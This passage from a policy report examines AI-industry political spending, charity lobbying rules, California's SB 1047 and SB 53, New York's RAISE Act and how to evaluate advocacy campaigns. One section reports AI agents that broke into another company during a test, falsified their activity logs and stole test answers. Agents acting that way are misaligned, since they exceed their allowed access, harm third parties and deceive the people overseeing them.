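wins out of 25, or 88%. Now suppose another network backs ten candidates in difficult races and raises each one's chance from 30% to 40%. Six of them will probably lose, but the money will have won one extra seat on average. The second network has the worse record and the larger effect.

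Other money can also hide the effect. Spending by Leading the Future and Public First may have partly cancelled out in New York, as spending by super PACs on the left and right often seems to do nationally. The groups' advertisements also don't always focus on AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that one of Leading the Future's committees spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Gober's primary win therefore shows little about what Texans think of AI rules.

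A super PAC can also influence politicians whose races it never enters. White argues that much of Fairshake's power came from legislators' fear of it, and that the November defeats have weakened that fear. Some candidates now attack their opponents for receiving AI money. In North Carolina, for example, an advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races in which campaigns' paid advertising criticised technology companies or called for holding them to account. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, so it has a reason to make the message look successful, but campaigns rarely pay to advertise a message that their own polls show doesn't work.

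The races are most useful to advocates as examples for legislators who worry that supporting an AI bill will bring millions of dollars in attacks. An advocate can fairly say that several opponents of industry money won in 2026, but can't promise the same result in a year that favours Republicans.

### The industry's case against state AI rules

AI companies are mainly asking for a single national law in place of separate state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

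This position has considerable merit. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so a strict law in California can affect people in Texas who had no vote on it. States may define "serious incident" differently or set conflicting deadlines. They also have less access than the federal government to secret information about foreign threats, which matters for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

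Complying with regulation can be hardest on small companies. Suppose each state's rules cost a company $50,000 a year in legal work and reports. Complying in all fifty states would cost $2.5 million a year, which is 25% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million and 0.025% for a company that earns $10 billion. Leading the Future makes the related argument that regulation protects the companies that are already largest.

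The argument is weaker against laws that cover only the biggest developers, because small companies would be exempt. States can also copy each other's definitions, which removes much of the conflict between their laws. And the case for a single law doesn't show that it should be weak. A federal law that overrode state rules and required independent tests would solve the problem of 50 systems. Overriding state rules without replacing them would remove the only binding safeguards.

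Advocates should therefore take the request for national rules seriously and ask what the federal law would require. If a company opposes every national standard strong enough to change its behaviour, consistent rules are probably not its main concern.

### Should advocates take money from an AI company?

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the Public First network, which makes it easy for opponents to present concern about AI as a business strategy. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over AI risk had been "orchestrated". The opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) accuses the company of amplifying fear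 to rig the industry's rules in its favor. Advocates who take Anthropic's money will have to answer such charges whether or not they are true.

Company money can also make a group's message less informative. In the earlier example of a costly signal, a safety group gained 2 from a delay even if its claim was false, so an official could trust a message that cost the group 3 to send. If a company pays 2 of that cost, the group pays only 1 and would send the message whether or not its claim was true. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a model by Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell in which company subsidies undermine a group's credibility for this reason.

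The damage can spread to groups that took no money. In a survey experiment by Edward Walker and Andrew Le, people who learned that a company had paid for a supposedly grassroots campaign lost trust in advocacy groups in general. That campaign had hidden its funding, so an openly declared grant may have a smaller effect.

A group can also become dependent on its funder. If it gets half its budget from one developer, it will find it hard to support a rule the developer opposes, even if nobody mentions the grant. The developer's interests can change too, particularly once it has public shareholders who expect profits.

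Anthropic replied that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that oppose AI regulation, WYSU (2026) reports. This argument is serious because few donors have both an interest in AI rules and tens of millions of dollars, and refusing the money could leave voters and legislators hearing mostly from companies that want weak rules. A company that pays to promote rules for itself may also be more believable than one that pays to avoid them, as long as the rules wouldn't hurt its competitors more than itself.

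Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition limits what the gift can pay for directly, but limits its overall effect less. If the non-profit had planned to spend $5 million from other donors on educating the public, it could use Anthropic's money for that and spend the $5 million on something else.

Whether to accept company money should depend on what the group does. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models, or advises a government on which developers to trust, has a strong reason to refuse because its value lies in its independence. A campaign group is freer to accept, but it should publish the amount and the conditions, and take no more than it could survive losing. A group with a $2 million budget can probably risk angering a donor who gives $200,000, but not one who gives $1 million. The group could also publish its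 position on the next major bill before accepting the money, so that outsiders can see whether it changes afterwards.

### How much a US charity can spend on lobbying

Tax law also restricts US charities that can receive tax-deductible donations. They may not support or oppose candidates, but they may lobby within limits. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is a vague standard. Most charities, though not churches or private foundations, can instead choose the "expenditure test" by filing a short form with the Internal Revenue Service.

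Under this test, a charity can spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. The overall limit is $1 million a year, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million. For a charity that spends $1.5 million, the limit in dollars is

$$0.20(500{,}000) + 0.15(500{,}000) + 0.10(500{,}000) = 225{,}000.$$

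It can spend up to a quarter of this, $56,250, on "grassroots" lobbying, which generally means asking the public to contact legislators about a specific bill. It can spend the rest on direct lobbying, such as paying staff to ask a senator to vote for the bill.

Suppose the charity pays a policy adviser $120,000 a year, and the adviser spends half their time on direct lobbying, which counts as $60,000 of lobbying spending. The charity also spends $80,000 on advertisements that ask readers to call their senators about an AI bill. Its total of $140,000 is below the overall limit of $225,000, but it has exceeded the grassroots limit by $23,750 and owes a 25% tax on the excess, or about $5,940. A charity that goes far over either limit for several years can lose its tax exemption.

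Charities can do more under these definitions than many realise. Asking a charity's own members to write to their senators counts as direct lobbying, so it doesn't use up the smaller grassroots allowance. Appeals to voters about a ballot measure also count as direct lobbying, because the voters are making the law. Comments on an agency's draft rule generally don't count as lobbying. Volunteers' unpaid hours don't count either, although the cost of organising the volunteers can.

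A charity that needs to spend more can set up a separate social welfare organisation, which can lobby without these limits and do some election work. Gifts to it aren't tax-deductible, and the charity can't let it use tax-deductible money for election work. The two organisations need separate accounts, and staff who work for both have to record which one they are working for.

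## A worked case: California's frontier AI bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The author, the governor and most of the legislators were the same, so comparing the two bills may show why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other.

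### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for preventing disasters. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

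An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a new state board would approve changes to the computing thresholds. The attorney general could sue for damages and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

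The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In a supporter's account, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, xAI supported the bill and Anthropic came to favour it after legislators acted on its feedback, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local (2026).

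The state Senate first passed the bill 32–1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Support had weakened by August, when the bill passed its final votes 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate (Wikipedia, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). These majorities were still comfortable, so the governor was the main obstacle. California's legislators almost never override a veto, and the Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to do so.

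In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people would use a system in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

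### What SB 53 kept

Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) also sponsored the second bill, with the Secure AI Project, according to a California Legislature floor analysis (2025). The table compares SB 1047 with the final text of the new law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over $10^{26}$ operations |
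| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Some duties for any developer; most only for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
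| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and many contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 had been stronger in July 2025. In late August the Assembly's appropriations committee removed a requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. On 5 September legislators made dozens more changes. Developers would have to report the theft of a model only if it led to death or injury. By then the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

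Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener's staff said they couldn't say who had asked for which change. The bill passed the Assembly 57–7 and the Senate 29–8.

### Why did Newsom sign the second bill?

Newsom's objections to SB 1047 only partly explain why he vetoed it and signed SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, does nothing about small specialised models and takes no account of where people use a system. If those had been his real reasons for the veto, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. His request for evidence better explains why he signed SB 53, which makes companies publish information that could guide later laws.

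SB 53 made a narrower demand, mostly requiring large developers to do what they had already promised. The blogger cainhillier's figures on niche issues suggest that narrowing the demand would help, though they are weak evidence. The narrowing also came with expert backing and weaker opposition, so its separate effect can't be measured.

**The expert working group.** The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check those disclosures.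 Senator Scott Wiener's bill had until then dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that on 9 July he added transparency rules based on the report.

Haas's theory predicts that experts matter when officials are unsure what to do, and *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) calls the report a "roadmap". But Newsom also needed a respectable reason to sign a bill similar to one he had vetoed. Transformer observes that the report mostly mirrored the policies he had rejected, apart from legal liability, which it barely discussed. Li had opposed SB 1047, so her support for transparency rules was probably more persuasive than another letter from Wiener's allies would have been.

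Audits were among the experts' main recommendations, but legislators removed them, which suggests that the experts' influence had limits. The advice legislators kept was mostly that large developers should do what they were already doing. Industry pressure could explain this outcome at least as well as expert influence could.

**The companies' positions.** Butler and Miller found that lobbying against a bill was especially strongly linked to its fate, so weaker opposition should have helped SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Meta called it "a step in that direction", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still argued that state AI bills risked violating constitutional limits on regulating trade between states. Wiener partly credited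 closer work with AI companies and the governor's office for the bill's success, according to CPO Magazine.

But companies may have objected less because legislators had already removed what they most disliked. In that case, the weaker bill would explain both the milder opposition and the governor's signature. AI companies were also divided in 2024, so a divided industry was not enough to get a bill signed.

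**Federal action.** In his veto message, Newsom pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. By September 2025 the Trump administration had given that institute a different mission, and Congress had tried and failed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In his signing message, Newsom justified SB 53 partly by the lack of national standards. Research on venues would predict this kind of move from Washington to the states.

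The prospect of federal rules may have affected the text too. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US agency. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal standard instead of its own, but only for incident reports and only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

Newsom may also have had political reasons to sign. Many people expected him to run for president in 2028, and Transformer suggested that standing up to technology companies could help him, although he also needed their money.

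### New York as a check

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, whose later campaign for Congress attracted millions of dollars from both AI networks, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes. That September the San Francisco Public Press suggested that the bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's. The New York bill set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations and made developers report incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also let state officials read most of what developers removed from their published safety plans.

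The bill lost much of this within months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. Developers now face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and the theft of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and large developers must register with a new state office.

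Hochul pressed for the changes, and industry groups had lobbied against the bill. Outsiders can't tell which cuts resulted from the lobbying and which she would have wanted anyway.

Part of the California explanation also fits New York. In both states, the legislature passed a strong bill and the governor accepted only a weaker one. This is consistent with Baumgartner's finding that the executive's position matters more than anyone else's. New York had no expert group like California's, so a governor can sign such a law without appointing one. Governor Hochul signed even though President Trump had issued an order against state AI rules about a week earlier.

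But New York is not an independent test. Hochul could answer complaints about conflicting state rules by copying California's law, which already reflected the California experts' advice.

### What three bills can't prove

Four explanations, each true or false, can combine in $2^4 = 16$ ways, and three bills can show at most three of those combinations. In California, all four conditions became more favourable between the two bills. Newsom might have signed SB 53 without the experts' report, or with the audits still in it. AI also became more capable during that year, which could have changed his mind without any lobbying.

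All three bills also reached a governor's desk, in states that Democrats control, so they offer little evidence about how to get a bill out of committee or persuade a Republican governor. And they can't show that SB 53 needed SB 1047 to come first. The veto led to the working group, but Newsom might have asked experts for advice anyway.

### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks by February, and OpenAI reportedly had to deny breaking the law. Wiener thought it was too soon to judge whether the law was working.

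The Hugging Face break-in that summer was its first serious test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm: death or injury from a stolen or altered model, death or injury from a model that is out of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk.

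The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the state could arguably have applied the fourth definition. It would still have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe more likely.

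Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and its text makes this plausible. The bill would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of their controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing the answers to a test did not increase the risk of mass casualties or a $500 million loss.

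The effect of losing the audit requirement is easier to see. The public learned much of what it knows about the break-in from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups that OpenAI chose to let investigate. They could examine only 18 days of events, and they agreed not to judge how well OpenAI had responded. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit whether or not a company wanted one.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in, and the state sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI has called for strengthening SB 53. Newsom's office told critics that the law "was designed to be updated".

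New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no record of enforcement yet. The office that will run it announced its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said that the state could require an AI "kill switch", much like the shutdown rule in SB 1047. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027.

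Congress could still override these laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which would set federal rules and block state laws specifically on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

### Was the narrower law a success?

Economic Security California Action called the signing of SB 53 a victory in its statement *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project called transparency rules "evidence-generating policy" that could help target later laws. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of which models and companies the law covers.

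*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, calls the law a "critical first step" that has already inspired New York and Illinois. This praise comes partly from an insider, since Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, helped lead the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic. The report also acknowledges that California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller information about serious incidents.

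Critics think the advocates gave up the most important parts of the bill. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments left out many of the people the law was supposed to protect. *California’s newly signed AI law* contends that the law gave large technology companies exactly what they wanted. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for Google or Meta. People harmed by an AI system can still sue under other laws, but SB 53 gives them no new right to damages.

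A rough calculation shows how much the advocates could afford to give up. In early September 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised SB 1047, put the chance that SB 53 would become law that month at about 75%. Suppose a second attempt at SB 1047 had a 20% chance. SB 53 was then the better choice if it was worth more than

$$\frac{0.20}{0.75} \approx 27\%$$

as much as SB 1047. Someone who mainly wanted companies to publish their safety plans could easily think so. Someone who wanted outsiders to check those plans might not.

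This calculation leaves out the law's effect on later bills. In New York, SB 53 gave Hochul a weaker text to copy, so it probably helped bring the RAISE Act down to its level. In California, it may be leading to stronger bills. In December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another new bill, SB 27, could limit how fast AI companies increase their models' abilities.

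SB 53 gave AB 1 an existing law to build on, but legislators might have introduced both bills even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53, because the break-in had made AI risk much harder to dismiss. Still, a signed law was probably better for the advocates than a second veto. The narrow definition of an incident now looks like their most damaging concession, because the state received no report when a leading developer's agents attacked another company. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign a stronger version.

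## Finding out whether a campaign worked

Outsiders can't tell which change persuaded Newsom to sign SB 53, even with two similar bills to compare and a long public record. A group running a campaign can learn more because it can decide what to record before anyone votes.

### Writing down the chain first

The group should first write down how it expects its work to lead to a decision. Beach and Raimondo's *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (2025), a World Bank guide, recommends describing each step as one person's action, another person's response and the reason for that response. For example, the group can check "The chair's assistant asks us for wording because the vote is in ten days and nobody in the office has time to write it", whereas "We brief the committee and the bill improves" leaves out the reason.

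Suppose a charity wants a state bill on AI incidents to cover AI agents that break into other companies' networks.

| Expected link | Sign that it has failed | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's assistant agrees that the bill has a gap | No reply to two follow-up emails | Dated notes of the meeting |
| The assistant asks for wording | The office uses another group's text | The request and the charity's draft |
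| The chair proposes the amendment | The committee's agenda leaves it out | Every published version of the bill |
| Undecided members support it | Members whom the charity counted as supporters vote no | The charity's vote count from the night before |
| The governor signs the bill with the clause intact | Negotiators narrow the clause | The final text, and who asked for the change |

A written plan makes it harder for a group to change its account of a campaign later. *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy* (Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues, 2013) describes how groups that evaluate themselves usually claim any favourable change as a victory and ignore areas without progress. For a later study, the researchers interviewed groups in Tennessee while a school voucher bill was still pending, and again after its sponsor withdrew it, so they had the groups' plans on record before anyone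 knew the result.

The charity should also record when other people acted. If the chair announced support for the amendment on 3 March and the charity first contacted the chair's office on 10 March, the charity can't have caused the announcement.

### Asking the officials

After the decision, someone from outside the charity should interview the officials involved, including those who opposed the amendment. The interviewer should ask how the decision came about before mentioning the charity, because people who know which group is paying for the interview tend to be polite about that group.

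Officials can credit a group with influence it didn't have. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, asked legislators and political insiders in three US states to rate the influence of groups that had lobbied on school bills. The list included an invented group, "Road to Educational Achievement", which received an average rating of 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7. A real group that scored 2.5 would therefore have little evidence that it mattered.

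Respondents also gave a bill's opponents more credit where the bill had failed. Those opponents may have had more influence, or respondents may have inferred it from the result. The response rate among legislators was 23% or lower in every state, so the survey may have missed legislators who had hardly noticed the campaigns.

An opponent's memory of rewriting a speech because of a charity's amendment is better evidence of the charity's influence than an ally's thanks. But opponents can also exaggerate a group's importance because of the "devil shift", the tendency to see adversaries as more powerful and malicious than they really are.

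### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a chain of events in a single case by looking for the evidence each link should have left. Beach and Raimondo distinguish evidence that evaluators "need to find" from evidence they would "love to find". If the first kind is missing, that casts serious doubt on the claim, but finding it may prove little because it could also fit other explanations. Evidence of the second kind would be surprising if the claim were false, so finding it strongly supports the claim.

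As with endorsements, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is true}}{\text{chance of the evidence if the claim is false}}.$$

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that the charity's briefing led the chair to propose the amendment, then learns that the charity met the chair's assistant beforehand. That meeting had to happen if the claim is true, but the charity meets most offices, so there was an 80% chance of it even if the claim is false. The evaluator's confidence rises only from 50% to 56%.

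The evaluator then finds that the amendment repeats a wrong section number from the charity's draft. Suppose the error had a 40% chance of appearing if the claim is true, because the legislature's lawyers often catch such mistakes, and a 2% chance if it is false. Confidence in the claim rises to 96%. If the lawyers had corrected the number, confidence would have fallen only to 43%.

The copied mistake proves where the wording came from, but the chair may already have decided to amend the bill and used the charity's draft to save time. If that possibility means the copied mistake had a 30% chance of appearing even when the claim is false, the two pieces of evidence together bring confidence to only 63%. To learn whether the amendment would have existed anyway, the evaluator needs to know what the chair planned before the briefing. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that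 evidence strong enough to confirm one explanation and rule out the others is rare.

Beach and Raimondo's own example is an evaluation of whether a World Bank report influenced a middle-income country's reform plan. The plan contained ideas from the report, but a think tank in the country had promoted similar ones. The evaluators compared dated drafts and found that many of the ideas appeared in the Bank's early drafts but not in the think tank's earlier work. Bank staff had also been meeting the think tank about once a month. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had "very probably" influenced the plan, which means about 80% on their scale. They could not interview the national officials, and they worked for a unit of the World Bank Group, so a sceptic might choose a lower figure. An AI group that keeps its dated drafts could make the same comparison with little effort.

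### Contribution analysis

A law often has several causes. Evaluators use contribution analysis to judge whether a group's work was one of them and what it added. *“Stronger with Breastmilk Only” Initiative in 5 African Countries*, which applied the method to a breastfeeding campaign in Burkina Faso, sets out six steps. Evaluators state the question, describe how the campaign was supposed to work and what could go wrong, and gather the existing evidence. They then write a "contribution story" that includes the challenges to it, look for more evidence, and revise the story.

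In the case of the AI amendment, a newspaper may have reported a break-in the week before the vote. A first explanation might be that the news gave the chair a reason to act and the charity supplied the definition. An evaluator could test this by checking whether a union had already sent the chair a similar definition.

The method's weakness is that almost any active group can find a story in which it helped, so the evaluator should say in advance what evidence would lead them to conclude that the group didn't contribute. It also helps if the group doesn't choose which campaigns to examine. Coffman, in *Week 9*, describes how Oxfam's British arm picked about eight campaigns at random each year and had outside evaluators trace each one.

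### What 36 professional evaluations left out

Professional evaluators often skip these precautions. Between 2016 and 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry provided about €1.2 billion to help civil society groups lobby and campaign, mainly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. *What can we learn from qualitative impact evaluations* (Sharma Waddington, Umezawa and White, 2025) assessed 36 evaluations of 32 of the programmes it funded. Most came from the Dialogue and Dissent scheme, and the rest from a fund for sexual and reproductive health.

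| | Dialogue and Dissent | Reproductive health |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 28 | 8 |
| Average overall score | 39% | 45% |
| Average score for handling bias | 17% | 14% |
| Evaluations rated low, medium and high confidence | 13, 13 and 2 | 2, 6 and 0 |
| Reported outcomes that were positive | 89% | 80% |
| Reported outcomes with an unclear contribution from the programme | 69% | 82% |

The low scores for handling bias reflect problems that evaluators could have predicted. Few evaluators considered other explanations for a change. Interviews often asked about the programme before asking what had changed, which encourages people to connect the two. Few evaluations clearly included well-informed outsiders, such as trade unionists who had taken no part in the programme.

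The high share of positive outcomes, 89%, is also suspicious, given that Sharma Waddington and colleagues compare advocacy to venture capital, where most investments fail. Only 11% of the Dialogue and Dissent outcomes were policy changes, and many of the rest were smaller gains, such as getting officials to talk to a group, so the figure doesn't mean that 89% of campaigns won. But most evaluators worked from lists of changes that had happened, which leave out plans that came to nothing. A charity can avoid this by asking its evaluator to report on every step in the original plan.

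The scores may be somewhat harsh, because some evaluators had taken precautions without describing them, and many evaluations also had other purposes, such as helping groups learn. Still, a donor who had only the reports couldn't have told which programmes had made a difference.

### Why a group's own experiment will often learn little

A charity can avoid the selection problem by choosing at random which legislators to brief. It could pair legislators by party, committee and past votes, then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to brief. It should choose its measure of success beforehand, such as cosponsoring a bill, and count everyone it planned to brief, including those who refused to meet. The committee chair is too important to risk leaving out, so the charity should brief the chair without a coin toss and exclude that office from the comparison.

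The difficulty is the number of legislators. Suppose 10% would cosponsor the bill without a briefing and 15% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the charity needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{(0.15-0.10)^2} \approx 680$$

legislators in each group, or 1,360 in total, more than twice as many as Congress has. With 50 legislators in each group, the charity could reliably detect only a rise from 10% to about 32%, which would be an extraordinary result for one briefing.

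Legislators also talk to one another. If a briefed member persuades a colleague in the comparison group, the measured difference shrinks even though the briefing worked. A charity that finds no difference in a small trial should therefore not conclude that its briefings are useless.

Groups in nine or ten states could run the same trial and combine their results, which would give them enough legislators. A charity working alone will usually learn more from comparing two versions of an email to its supporters, because it may have thousands of them to divide at random. This comparison won't show whether the supporters' calls to legislators change a law.

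### What does an extra law cost?

Donors comparing campaigns may want a price. Suppose a $1 million campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 5% to 8%. The cost per expected law is

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{0.08-0.05} \approx \$33\text{ million}.$$

In other words, a donor would have to pay for about 33 such campaigns to get one extra law on average.

Nobody can observe that three-point increase in the bill's chances. If the campaign raised them by only one point, the price is $100 million, and if it raised them by ten, the price is $10 million. The donor's money could even have made the law less likely to pass, if the campaign provoked opponents.

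Whether the bill passes is weak evidence of whether the campaign helped. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that the campaign raised the bill's chance of passing from 5% to 8% and that it did nothing. The donor should then be 62% confident that the campaign helped if the bill passes, and 49% confident if it fails.

Past data can't easily show what would have happened without lobbying. De Figueiredo and Richter cite a finding that a firm that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next, so researchers have few years without lobbying for comparison.

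Matt Lerner reviewed research on inside lobbying in the US Congress and was 85% confident that such lobbying can change policy, and 70% confident that a dollar spent opposing a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent supporting one. The review mentions no controlled experiments. Experiments with lobbyists in state legislatures have produced mostly null results, which is a reason to be somewhat less confident.

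Lerner then simulated campaigns for socially valuable policies. The simulation assumed that a campaign would probably cost $20,000 to $10 million and raise a policy's chance of adoption by zero to five percentage points. The median result was $879 per year of healthy life gained, which would be cheap, but the middle 70% of results ran from $0 to about $247,000.

These results depend on ranges that Lerner chose by judgment. Lerner had found almost no published studies with null results, suspected that researchers had left some unpublished, and advised against taking an effect size from the literature. The $879 figure is therefore weak support for funding any particular campaign. For AI policy, the most useful part of the simulation may be its 10% chance that a policy does harm, because advocates rarely estimate the probability that their own proposal is a mistake.

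A donor who is unsure about a campaign's effect should average the possible effects before calculating the price per point. If a $100 million campaign is equally likely to have gained one point or five, the average is three points and the price is about $33 million per point. Averaging the two possible prices, $100 million and $20 million, gives $60 million and makes the campaign look almost twice as expensive as it is.

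### Common mistakes

Many groups count their meetings, a number that nearly always goes up whether or not the next link in the chain holds.

Groups also take full credit for victories they shared. Suppose eight charities each spend $1 million on a bill, and each tells its donors that it won a law for $1 million. Each may be right that the bill would have failed without it, but a donor who funded all eight paid $8 million for one law. The charities could publish a joint account of who did what, which would also let them check each other's claims.

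Harms that a group prevented are easy to overlook. If a charity gets a dangerous exemption removed from a bill, the final law contains no trace of its work. The charity should keep the draft with the exemption and any evidence that the exemption had enough votes to pass. Without that evidence, it may be taking credit for stopping something that was already going to fail.

Judging a long campaign after one legislative session is a mistake too. The advocates who wanted hearing tests for newborns would have looked like failures for most of a decade. Sharma Waddington and colleagues suggest also assessing a group's abilities, such as keeping campaign material ready until the right moment. But a group could excuse any failure by saying that these things take ten years. So it should write down at the start what it expects to achieve within two years, perhaps a committee hearing and a sponsor from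 each party, and what it will stop doing if it has neither.
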